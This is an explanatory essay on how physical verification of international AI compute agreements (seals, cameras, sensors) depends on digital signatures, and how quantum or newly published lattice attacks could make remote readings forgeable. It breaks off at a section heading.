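# Physical verification of AI computing and its hidden dependence on digital signatures

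## What physical verification means and why remote readings need authentication

Physical verification of AI computing means checking compliance with an agreement about AI by examining buildings and machines. Inspectors count chips, cameras watch the halls, seals show whether someone has opened a rack, and meters record the equipment's electricity use. Proposals for international agreements rely on hardware because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Every such scheme involves an inspectorate, which receives the readings and checks compliance, and an operator, which runs the inspected site. The scheme has to allow for the possibility that the operator cheats.

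Some measures work only while an inspector is present. Others produce remote readings, which are data that a device at the site sends to the inspectorate when no inspector is there. Remote readings cost less than visits and can run day and night, but they depend on cryptography. Most often they use a digital signature, a value attached to a message that shows who sent it and that nobody has changed it.

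*Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues, 2014) describes a battery-powered seal built by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, for containers of material under international safeguards, the inspection system for civilian nuclear material. A loop of optical fibre secures the container. If someone opens it, the loop breaks and the device sends a message to the inspectorate's headquarters. If the same seal were fitted to the door of a rack of AI chips whose operator had promised not to move or rewire them, an office in another country might receive the word "closed" every hour. To rely on that message, the office would have to accept two separate claims. The first is that light still runs round the loop, so nobody has opened the door in a way that breaks it. The second is that the message came from this seal, that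 it describes the present, and that nobody altered it on the way.

Either claim can be false while the other is true. An operator can unbolt the back of the rack and empty it without breaking the loop, and the seal will keep sending genuine "closed" messages. An operator can also cut the loop, silence the device and send its own "closed" messages, which the office will accept if they pass whatever check it applies. Better routing of the fibre helps only against the first trick, and cryptography only against the second.

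### The measures in the AI proposals

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives one of the longest lists of verification measures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers sensors and network devices in more detail. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, working draft) adds a guard against hidden radio and sound signals.

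| Measure | What it registers | What it should show | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and chip count | Identifiers of a random sample of chips | The declared chips are where the operator says they are | Scher and Thiergart |
| Perimeter and portal monitoring | Everything that enters or leaves through watched gates | No chips come or go unrecorded | Scher and Thiergart |
| Cameras inside the halls | Activity around chips and cables | Nobody removes, adds or alters chips, or changes the links between them | Scher and Thiergart |
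| Seals and tamper-evident packaging | Attempts to open or alter a chip | Tampering has left no trace | Scher and Thiergart |
| Power, temperature and electromagnetic sensors | Physical signs of chips at work | The total amount of computing matches the declared work | Baker and colleagues |
| Network taps | Data that pass between parts of a cluster | The declared work is what the machines really ran | Baker and colleagues |
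| Radio and acoustic sensors | Suspicious emissions from servers | No hidden channel leads out of the site | Cankaya |

Most of the plans give human inspectors a large role. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds on-site inspectors in seven and challenge inspections, which a party can demand on suspicion, in six. Five include cameras, and five include power monitoring, though to find hidden facilities rather than to watch declared ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates power monitoring as deployable today for coarse detection.

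Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison has no separate row for seals but includes them under other items. Scher and Thiergart group seals with video surveillance under tamper-evident chips, and warn that such measures help to detect a violator but do not prevent tampering. Cankaya has inspectors occasionally check seals on random samples, at sites that have them, and does not accept seals or signing keys as the only layer of defence.

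A tamper-proof device keeps intruders out, while a tamper-evident one only has to show that somebody got in. Koopmanschap and Barten write of "tamper-proof" cameras; Baker and colleagues want cameras that are "tamper-evident and checked on-site", and count them only as a supplement to stronger methods. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate. It is certainly the easier standard to meet. But an office abroad can't learn of scratches on a housing until somebody visits, so Baker and colleagues would have inspectors routinely examine a random sample of the enclosures around sensors and taps. The alternative is a housing with electronics that report the intrusion, but that report needs authentication like any other.

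The fullest account of remote reading comes from export control, where the aim is to confirm that chips have stayed in the country to which they were sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates the effectiveness of on-site inspections as high and that of two forms of remote video as medium. In the first form, fixed cameras film the data centre, each in view of at least one other. Each camera's hardware holds an identity certificate, a cryptographic credential that lets the auditor confirm which device took the footage. In the second, staff carry a camera through the halls on the auditor's instructions, and the stream contains signed timestamps and location data. The main worry is that a deepfake could replace the live picture, so auditors should also demand unscripted actions, such as holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald concede that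 spoofing remains possible, but signed timestamps make it harder because the cheat must forge the data in real time without disturbing the session. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* combines tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access with attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a key built into it.

Several designs let very little data out. Baker and colleagues consider disconnecting the monitoring devices from the internet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that captures a cluster's network traffic for later checking, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes combining purpose-built hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. In Cankaya's system, the operator keeps the records and the inspectorate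 receives only short signed fingerprints of them; sensors that listen for stray signals send only an alarm. These designs reduce remote readings but don't eliminate them, and the inspectorate must be able to identify the sender of even a single alarm.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues instead start with continuous physical access for inspectors. They would forbid groups of chips larger than 16 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips should allow fewer inspections. Scher and Thiergart write that more access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. As a regime replaces inspections with devices, it relies more on cryptography.

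### The operator as adversary

Coram and colleagues explicitly assume that the operator is an adversary. The seal is in the operator's building, and its messages pass through that building before they reach the internet. Even network equipment that the inspectorate supplies and controls is on the same premises, where someone could break into it.

A private line to headquarters is not an easy solution either, because the operator worries that the sensors could spy on it. Baker and colleagues would therefore let the inspected side scan the devices and physically limit what they send and how much. Readings from a seal would then pass through whoever enforces these limits before reaching headquarters.

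AI verification also faces a strong adversary. Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine the most capable states, with physical access to the chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on circumvention. Cankaya assumes that a government and all its companies collude, and that they can rehearse an attack in secret on replicas of the monitoring equipment. Their wish to stay hidden limits them. A covert adversary, a term Cankaya takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, cheats only if the expected gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught. Jamming the seal works poorly for such an operator because the office notices the silence. The operator has to fill the gap with plausible messages, so being able to forge them is far more useful to it than being able to break equipment. A failed check does not prove cheating, though, because a stray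 bit flip can produce the same mismatch as an attack, as Cankaya notes. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure for distinguishing malfunctions from attacks.

Staged evidence already features in a criminal case, the 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the case, non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. A signed video of those replicas would still have been authentic. Being in the room was not enough either, so Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the machines run and to check the labels for tampering. For stronger confirmation, they suggest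 having a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically, which would make the in-person inspection depend on keys too.

### Hashes, keys and certificates

A hash function turns a message of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash, that serves as a fingerprint of the message. The same message always gives the same hash, a small change gives a very different one, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash. A hash alone doesn't protect against the operator, who can replace the message and the hash together. To prevent this, the sender has to mix in something the operator doesn't have.

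One candidate is a shared secret key, a long random number that the seal and the inspectorate both hold. The seal computes a check value, called a message authentication code (MAC), from the message and the key, and the inspectorate repeats the calculation and compares the results. Sandia's first generation of the seal worked this way. (Coram and colleagues also call this a "digital signature", but stricter usage keeps that term for the method with two keys.) Anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, so a thief who copies the key at headquarters, or while someone loads it into the device, can forge messages. But the method needs little computation, which matters because the battery has to last several years, and the simpler electronics are easier to examine for hidden functions.

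A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and never leaves the seal, which can generate the key internally. The public key only checks signatures, and anyone may have it.

A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature schemes, shows the steps. Suppose the seal's public key is the pair of numbers 55 and 3, and its private key is 27. The seal writes the text "Seal 41, message 1207, 14:00, closed", and suppose the hash of this text is 8. To sign, the seal raises 8 to the power 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 2. It sends the text and the 2. The office hashes the text it received and gets 8. It then raises the signature to the power 3, from the public key, and gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The numbers match, so the office accepts the message.

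At 14:30 the operator opens the rack. At 15:00 it blocks the seal's alarm and sends "Seal 41, message 1208, 15:00, closed". This message has the hash 13, but the operator has no valid signature for it and attaches the old one. The office computes 8 from that signature instead of 13 and rejects the message. The right signature would have been 7, since 7 × 7 × 7 = 343, which leaves 13 after division by 55. With numbers this small, the operator could find the 7 by trial, or split 55 into 5 × 11 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits, and the scheme is safe only as long as nobody can do the same with numbers that large.

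The text includes the message number and the time because a signature does not expire by itself. Without them, yesterday's genuine "closed" message would still pass the check today. The office can confirm that a message is current by using a counter, a reliable clock, or a fresh random number that it sends and the seal must include in its signed reply.

The office also needs to know that the public key, 55 and 3, belongs to seal 41. Sandia's second-generation seal sent its public key over the operator's network when it first connected. In a man-in-the-middle attack, an operator could intercept that key, substitute its own, and from then on alter and re-sign every message undetected. The third generation prevents this by having a signing authority under the inspectorate's control sign the seal's public key over a secure channel, for instance at headquarters, before the seal reaches the site.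 The office already holds the authority's public key, so it can check the signature.

A certificate is the general form of this idea. It is a statement, signed by an authority the reader trusts, that a certain public key belongs to a certain device. Sandia left out the extra fields of ordinary internet certificates, such as validity dates. Either way, the office now relies on two signatures, the authority's on the key and the seal's on the message, and an attacker needs to forge only one of them.

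### Authenticity and secrecy

Encryption hides a message's contents, while a digital signature lets the recipient check its origin. Sandia's seal both encrypts and signs its messages, using separate keys, so one protection can be removed without the other. Coram and colleagues describe a case in which the inspectorate, after finishing its checks, gives the operator an old encryption key and the seal's public key. The operator can then read the old messages and confirm that they are genuine, but it cannot sign new ones.

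In AI data centres, the operator usually cares more about secrecy and the inspectorate more about authenticity. Cankaya's system serves both with signed hashes. The inspectorate learns nothing about the work the chips did, but the operator commits to a record and must later produce randomly chosen parts of it that match the hashes. Encryption can also make forgery harder. In Sandia's second-generation system, for example, an operator without the encryption key could not swap the public key unnoticed. But encryption is a poor substitute for authentication, because with some common ciphers, someone who knows what an encrypted message says can change it without the key.

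### What is left without the signature

Sandia's seal also uses its keys to report intrusion. When it detects an attempt to get inside its housing, it destroys them and falls back on a default key, which the office can detect. This works as long as nobody else can sign with the original keys. If the operator can forge signatures, for example because a quantum computer has calculated the private key from the public one, the seal still destroys its keys, but the operator can keep sending the office a correctly signed "closed" message every hour.

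If the signature proves nothing, an inspector at the rack can examine the fibre loop and the housing as well as before, but the office abroad has only a message that the operator could have written. For each measure in the table, the question is therefore what the physical part still proves without the signature, and to whom.

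## How signatures could become forgeable and what would remain secure

The operator in the toy example only had to split 55 into 5 × 11 to forge a message from seal 41. Ordinary computers cannot split the number in a real RSA key. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a large quantum computer do it quickly. The same method would also break elliptic-curve signatures, the other kind in wide use.

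### Shor's algorithm

Shor's algorithm looks for a repeating pattern instead of searching for the factors directly. Take a number that shares no factor with 55, say 12, and keep multiplying by 12, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 55. The results are 12, 34, 23, 1 and then 12 again, so the pattern has length 4. Halfway through comes 34, whose square leaves the remainder 1. It follows that 34² − 1, which equals 33 × 35, is a multiple of 55. Neither 33 nor 35 is a multiple of 55 on its own, so each must contain one of its factors: 33 contains 11, and 35 contains 5. (Some starting numbers don't work, and the attacker then tries another.)

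The operator then computes (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 and looks for a number that, when multiplied by 3 and divided by 40, leaves a remainder of 1. That number is 27, the seal's private key, because 3 × 27 = 81, which is 1 more than 2 × 40. The operator can now attach the correct signature, 7, to its false "closed" message.

An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly, even with huge numbers, except for finding the length of the pattern. For a real key, that length can run to hundreds of digits. A quantum computer can work on a combination of many exponents at once and make the results interfere, so that a measurement probably gives a number from which the pattern's length can be calculated. In the standard version, the work grows with roughly the cube of the key length. Doubling the key length therefore makes the attack take about eight times as much work, so using longer keys is a poor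 defence.

An elliptic-curve signature relies on a different problem. The public key is a point made by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times, and an attacker has to recover that number, called a discrete logarithm. This problem also has a hidden repeating pattern. Elliptic-curve keys are easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA keys because they are shorter, typically 256 bits compared with 2,048 or more.

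In both cases the attacker needs only the public key. An attack on one seal's key compromises only that seal, but an attack on the signing authority's key would let the operator certify false keys for every device that relies on that authority.

Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to forge signatures have fallen sharply. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. He kept the earlier assumptions about the hardware's error rate and speed, so the reduction came from better methods. A week per key is far too slow to hijack a live web connection, but it would be fast enough for an operator who wants to forge readings from a seal that stays on the same door for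 years.

Nobody is known to have such a machine. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a White House budget office memo to US federal agencies, Vought (2026) expects one may arrive in the coming decade. According to Semafor, Google has warned that cryptography needs to be ready by 2029, and the quantum-computing scientist Scott Aaronson agrees this would be wise. The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption* cites experts who see a significant chance of such machines arriving between 2029 and 2031.

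Attacks using ordinary computers are also improving somewhat. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (9 November 2026), Kovacs reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had found cheaper ways to forge signatures under 1,024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys themselves. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, but an inspectorate with old equipment in the field should check the equipment's key length.

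### The published lattice results

Most of the planned replacements for RSA and elliptic curves use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. It is easy to pick a grid point and move slightly away from it, but hard to recover the original point with only an awkward description of the grid. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, describe lattices as the first technique that will replace elliptic curves. NIST, the US standards institute, has standardised ML-DSA for digital signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys. Both use structured lattices, which have an algebraic pattern that lets a short key describe a large grid but that attackers could also try to exploit.

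On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results that an unreleased Claude model had found. One describes a new quantum attack on the kind of problem that underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers. The group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers.

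The group gives the attack's running time as roughly n^(p(k) × log n), where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and p(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed and n grows, the running time rises much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. But the two standards fix n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k, which appears in the exponent.

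The formula is a poor guide to how much computation the attack needs at real sizes, because it leaves out the constants and the part that depends on k. Taken literally, n^(log₂ n) with n = 256 is only 2^64 steps, which a large organisation could manage on ordinary machines. With the missing parts included, the group found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the standards. That number has 302 digits, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) points out. The older attacks on these standards need much less computation, but they too are far beyond practical reach.

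This is a first estimate, made with the help of AI models, and the group expects improvements to the attack soon. It is not yet known whether those improvements will make the real standards easier to break. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic still counts both standards among the strongest public-key algorithms but now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers strengthened its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit.

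In a footnote, the Cryptography Incident Review Group mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. The attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles always take exponentially long to solve. The group calls them "slightly subexponential" but doesn't estimate how much computation they need, so they are not evidence of a practical threat. They do show a possible route to forging lattice signatures before anyone has a large quantum computer. Anthropic reported no improvement in non-quantum attacks on any mainstream lattice system.

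Anthropic had already published an attack on another lattice signature scheme, HAWK, in July. HAWK was a candidate for standardisation, and according to The Hacker News (2026) no production software had to change in response. It was the only lattice scheme among the nine signature candidates that NIST had advanced in May. The other eight are not based on lattices and could be alternatives if ML-DSA failed.

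### Private disclosures and rumours

On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. One reason it gave was that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (NSA, 2026). It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat. The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to those cryptographic systems.

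None of the three agencies named the algorithms or described the discoveries. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's papers. The NSA referred to several companies, and its detailed guidance leaves the lattice standards in place. In that guidance, the NSA does not claim that anyone has broken the older algorithms, and it allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Allowing RSA would be odd if the NSA knew of a fast way to factor, although it may have carried over its existing list of approved algorithms.

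Outsiders have offered their own explanations. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that companies had been briefed on information that could not yet be made public. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* reports that, when asked which systems were at risk, he said people should reckon with anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's guidance as a possible reason to abandon certain 256-bit elliptic curves sooner. According to The Block, the investor Nic Carter suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster non-quantum method for factoring or discrete logarithms, or that the NSA might be worried about lattices in general. These are interpretations, and the first two would matter most for existing seals and cameras.

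The claim that an AI laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA began as a rumour. *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) traces it to a blog comment of 24 November, since struck out, in which Aaronson wrote that he had heard many such rumours and did not know how much to believe. An app developer repeated the claim on 28 November, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard it too. Two days later, Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining it, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) called the claims false on 1 December. The NSA issued its warning the next day, but experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller,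 2026) still saw no evidence on 3 December that AI had cracked modern encryption.

As of that date, nobody had published a practical attack on 2,048-bit RSA, the common elliptic curves or ML-DSA. However, the wording of the joint statement does not cover a risk that matters to an inspectorate. An attack that is very expensive for each key would pose no widespread threat to banks or websites, but it could still be worthwhile for a state that wants to forge the readings of a few hundred devices at its own data centres.

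### Three cases

Because nobody can say which algorithms will fail, it helps to fix three cases against which to test each physical measure.

| Case | What the inspectorate can no longer trust | What can still authenticate a remote reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | RSA and elliptic-curve signatures | Lattice signatures such as ML-DSA, hash-based signatures, MACs |
| B | RSA, elliptic-curve and lattice signatures | Hash-based signatures, MACs, perhaps schemes built on other mathematics |
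| C | Every public-key method except hash-based signatures | Hash-based signatures, and MACs whose keys somebody delivered in person |

Case A is the one governments are preparing for, and a large quantum computer would cause it. A fast factoring method for ordinary computers would break RSA signatures but not elliptic-curve ones, which do not depend on factoring. An inspectorate with devices of both kinds in the field would still face much the same work as in Case A.

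Case B also requires a practical attack on structured lattices. The 2026 results make this case more plausible, but it is still far from likely. Even in Case B, other foundations might remain secure, such as those of the remaining NIST candidates, though none has had as many years of scrutiny as RSA.

Case C is partly a decision about trust, because an inspectorate might adopt it after several breaks in quick succession, or from the start if it doesn't want to rely on any algebraic problem staying hard for a decade. It differs from case B most in how secret keys reach a device. Two parties who have never met can normally use public-key cryptography to agree on a shared key over an open line. In case C they can't, so an inspector has to load the key before installation or carry it to the site. A weaker form of this problem can appear in case A, where a MAC key that a seal and its headquarters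 agreed on by an elliptic-curve exchange is exposed even though the MAC itself is sound.

A device can also attach two signatures to each message, with the office accepting the message only if both are valid. Vought describes such hybrids for the transition, usually with one traditional and one post-quantum algorithm, and warns that they are complex and resource-intensive. An elliptic-curve signature paired with ML-DSA remains secure in case A but not in case B. ML-DSA paired with a hash-based signature remains secure in all three cases, which fits the Cryptography Incident Review Group's advice to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations.

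### Why hashes and MACs hold up better

Shor's algorithm needs a repeating pattern, and a good hash function or MAC has none that anyone knows how to use. An attacker is left with guessing, where a quantum computer offers a smaller advantage. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches N possibilities in about √N steps. A MAC with a 128-bit secret key has 2^128 possible keys, and Grover's algorithm reduces the work of finding the right one to about 2^64 steps. Using a 256-bit key brings the work back to about 2^128 steps.

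The danger is smaller than even the halved figure implies, because the steps have to run one after another and each contains a complete calculation of the MAC. A quantum computer running a million steps a second, which is a generous assumption, would need about 585,000 years to complete 2^64 of them. Splitting the search among 10,000 machines would make it only 100 times faster, because each machine's search time shrinks with the square root of its share of the keys. One seal would still take nearly 6,000 years.

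In a second kind of attack on hash functions, the operator prepares two different records with the same hash, reports one and keeps the other for later. Finding such a pair for a 256-bit hash takes about 2^128 attempts on ordinary computers. The best-known quantum method would in theory need only about 2^85, but also an impractically large quantum memory. A longer hash solves this too. UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition* lists hashes of 384 or 512 bits among the algorithms the NSA approves.

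Hash-based signatures inherit this strength. In the simplest kind, the private key is a list of random numbers and the public key is the list of their hashes. To sign a message, the device reveals some of the random numbers, chosen according to the message's hash. A forger would have to work backwards from a published hash to a number the device has not revealed. NIST has standardised a more elaborate version, SLH-DSA, though its signatures are large. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* notes that the lattice attack does not affect SLH-DSA.

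None of this is proof, because the figures assume that guessing is the best available attack, and a flaw in a particular hash function could change that. The Tech Portal reports that in July Anthropic published an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher, which has no more exploitable algebraic structure than a hash function. The attack did not affect the full version. Case C is therefore a judgement about what is least likely to fail.

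In the technical appendix to his memo, Vought also advises federal agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric (shared) keys, which MACs use. He gives no reason, but for a government with millions of users, the difficulty of distributing secret keys would be reason enough. An inspectorate that prepares every seal in its own workshop would have less difficulty distributing them.

### What happens to old records

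Suppose signatures become forgeable in 2032, when the office holds five years of hourly "closed" messages from seal 41. If the office received and checked the messages before then, and has kept them where the operator cannot alter them, they are still as good evidence as before. The office no longer needs the signatures because its own archive records what arrived and when.

Data still stored at the site, such as recordings that cameras and sensors may hold until an inspector collects them, lose that protection. An operator who has worked out the private key can delete a recording from 2029, write a new one, date it 2029 and sign it. The signature does not expose the false date, because the date is just part of the message being signed. But if one of the signed hashes in Cankaya's design reached headquarters before the key was broken, the operator still cannot produce a different record that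 matches it.

Forgeable signatures would do the most damage to proof for third parties. Seal 41, for example, might have sent an "open" message in 2029 that the inspectorate wants to show to another government in 2033. Before the break, the signature would have been strong evidence, since only the seal could have made it. After the break, the operator can claim that the inspectorate forged the message, and nothing in the message refutes this. An innocent operator also can no longer use old signed readings to defend itself. A MAC never offers proof to third parties, because the inspectorate holds the same key as the seal.

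The inspectorate can guard against this if it acts early. Every month, it could publish a hash of its whole archive or deposit the hash with several governments. Anyone could later confirm that the archive existed on that date and has not changed since. A fresh post-quantum signature from an independent timestamping service would serve the same purpose. Coram and colleagues suggest giving the operator a seal's public key once the checks are over. This needs the same precaution, because once the signature scheme is broken, the public key is enough to fabricate a whole history for that seal.

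An inspectorate may also not know when signatures became forgeable. A state that acquires a suitable quantum computer has good reason to keep it secret, so the public announcement could come years after the first forgery. Records from that interval would be doubtful even if they reached headquarters on time, because regular deposits establish a record's date but not whether someone could already forge signatures on that date.

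### Migration dates and ten-year devices

An adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it has the means, but it can't forge signatures until it has learned how. This probably explains why the US timetable puts secrecy first. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order of 22 June 2026, sets separate dates for key establishment, which protects secrecy, and for digital signatures. These dates apply to the most important federal systems, except national security systems.

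| Who | Date | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, high-value and high-impact systems | 31 December 2030 | Post-quantum key establishment |
| The same US systems | 31 December 2031 | Post-quantum digital signatures |
| US agencies, remaining systems | 2035 | Migration complete |
| US national security systems | 1 January 2027 | New purchases quantum-resistant |
| US military systems | End of 2030, end of 2031 | Support, then use, of post-quantum cryptography |
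| UK organisations | 2028, 2031, 2035 | Planning done, priority systems moved, everything moved |

Vought gives the 2035 date for the remaining agency systems, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the purchasing rule. The Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy* gives the military dates and allows exceptions. Biometric Update reports the British dates, which are recommendations from the National Cyber Security Centre. None of these rules would cover an international inspectorate, which would have to set its own.

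A camera or seal that enters service on 1 January 2027 and lasts ten years will still be running at the end of 2036. That is five years after the US deadline for signatures and seven years after the end of 2029, when Google says cryptography should be ready. Any ten-year device installed since January 2022 will also still be in service at the US deadline. Dustin Moody, a cryptographer at NIST, told The Korea Times that past transitions took 10 to 15 years. A transition of that length, counted from NIST's first post-quantum standards in 2024, would end between 2034 and 2039.

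An inspectorate buying devices now must therefore decide which of the three cases they should survive. The NSA warns that algorithms built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, and asks buyers to insist on spare processing power and memory for later updates. According to UA.News, the signature algorithm on the NSA's approved list is ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA. A seal that can use only ML-DSA-87 would meet the 2031 deadline and survive case A, but in case B someone would have to go to the site and replace it.

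## How to find the cryptography inside a physical measure

An inspectorate has to find its digital signatures before it can replace them, and the checklist that the NSA issued on 2 December 2026 starts with the same task. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, operators of national security systems should list their public-key algorithms, digital signatures and the mechanisms that validate firmware, the software built into a device.

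Researchers on nuclear safeguards did something similar five years earlier. *Quantum Information Science And Its Implications For International Safeguards* (Gariazzo, Poczatek and colleagues, 2021) presented a study by Sandia and Argonne, another US government laboratory. The researchers reviewed every data-security requirement the IAEA had published and assessed whether quantum computers could break the encryption standards it prescribes for its instruments and communications. They also recommended near-term steps to protect past, present and future safeguards data. Before that, *Quantum Computers and Preparing Future-Proof Encryption* (Doiron, 2018) had given the IAEA's safeguards symposium a five-minute introduction to the problem.

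A review of the rules shows which algorithms are at risk. Tracing a single reading is a better way to learn which conclusions about a site depend on those algorithms.

### Five steps

1. Write down the claim that the reading supports.
2. Trace the reading from the physical effect to the person who relies on it.
3. Mark who controls each link.
4. At each link, suppose that the operator can produce valid signatures, and ask what evidence would still contradict a false report.
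5. Repeat this for the device's identity, its clock, the commands that configure it, its firmware updates and the inspectorate's own database.

The claim should be a statement about the site that could turn out to be false, such as "rack 12 is closed now" or "nobody opened rack 12 in March". An inspector can confirm the first by looking, but needs traces or records to confirm the second. "Seal 41 reports closed" doesn't qualify, because it is only a statement about a message.

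A reading usually passes through more steps than people expect before an analyst sees it. In a fibre seal, light falls on a detector, electronics turn it into a number, and firmware turns the number into the word "closed" and adds the time. The device then signs the message and sends it over the operator's network and the internet to a server at headquarters, which checks the signature and stores the message for the analyst. The signature protects the message only between the device and the server, so if an error arises before signing, the device signs a message that is already wrong.

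Control means being able to change a device unnoticed, and the owner doesn't always have it. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* (Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, 2017) points out that most industries regard the period of use as fairly safe because the owner controls access to the equipment. In safeguards it can be the most exposed period, since the equipment sits in the operator's building. The paper recommends recording who has access at every stage of a device's life, from design to disposal. Repair by the manufacturer and passage through customs both count as changes of control. Even a discarded device can show an adversary how its seals work.

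In step 4, a second sensor adds little if its messages also rely on signatures, because the operator can forge both sets of readings so that they agree. The inspectorate needs evidence that reaches it by some other means, such as a MAC whose key an inspector loaded by hand, a hash that arrived before the break, or a physical trace that someone will find at the next visit. How soon that evidence would expose the forgery also matters. Haddal and colleagues report that the IAEA typically tested unattended equipment for 90 days because it ran that long between visits, so a trace that only an inspector can find may go unnoticed for three months.

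Step 5 is needed because a reading also depends on things that don't appear in the message. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) lists many of them for industrial equipment, which often uses less cryptography than office computers. In this equipment, public keys can authenticate devices, sign messages, check software at start-up and protect remote connections. For each function, the table shows what an inspectorate loses if it relied on a signature that no longer proves anything.

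| Function | What the signature was meant to show | What the inspectorate no longer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | This public key belongs to this device | Which device sent the reading, if any did |
| Clock | The time setting came from a trusted source | When an event happened |
| Configuration commands | The inspectorate chose the settings | What the device was set to record |
| Firmware updates | An approved author wrote the program | Whether the device records what it detects |
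| Inspectorate's database | Only authorised staff changed the records | Whether stored readings and key lists are genuine |

The database may depend on public keys too, which is easy to overlook because it sits in the inspectorate's own building. Staff who log in from elsewhere and suppliers who send software updates often use public keys to prove who they are. An intruder who altered the list of device keys could make the office reject genuine messages and accept false ones.

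### Four possible results

The result belongs to a claim, since one device can support several claims that fare differently.

| Result | When it applies | After a signature break |
|---|---|---|
| No cryptography needed | An inspector observes the fact directly | Nothing changes |
| Shared-key cryptography only | MACs protect the readings and everything in step 5 that needs authentication | Remote reading continues while the keys stay secret |
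| Public-key cryptography with an in-person fallback | The remote reading needs a signature, but a visit can establish the same claim | The inspectorate has no assurance until somebody visits |
| Public-key cryptography with no fallback | The remote reading needs a signature, and a visit would come too late to establish the claim | The claim loses its support |

Fewer checks rely on direct observation alone than it seems. An inspector who compares serial numbers with a list on a laptop also depends on whatever protects the list from tampering, though a printed copy from headquarters would remove that dependence.

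It is also easy to misclassify a measure as shared-key, because a single public-key step anywhere in the chain makes the whole measure depend on public-key cryptography. Sandia's fourth-generation seal encrypts its messages with a shared key, but Coram and colleagues explain that the seal and headquarters establish this key by public-key methods, so the key is only as safe as those methods. Likewise, a seal that protects its readings with a MAC still depends on public-key cryptography if it uses an elliptic-curve signature to decide whether to accept firmware.

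The assumption in step 4 is that the operator can forge any signature, so hash-based signatures count as public-key cryptography here, even though they remain secure in cases A, B and C.

### What a visit can replace

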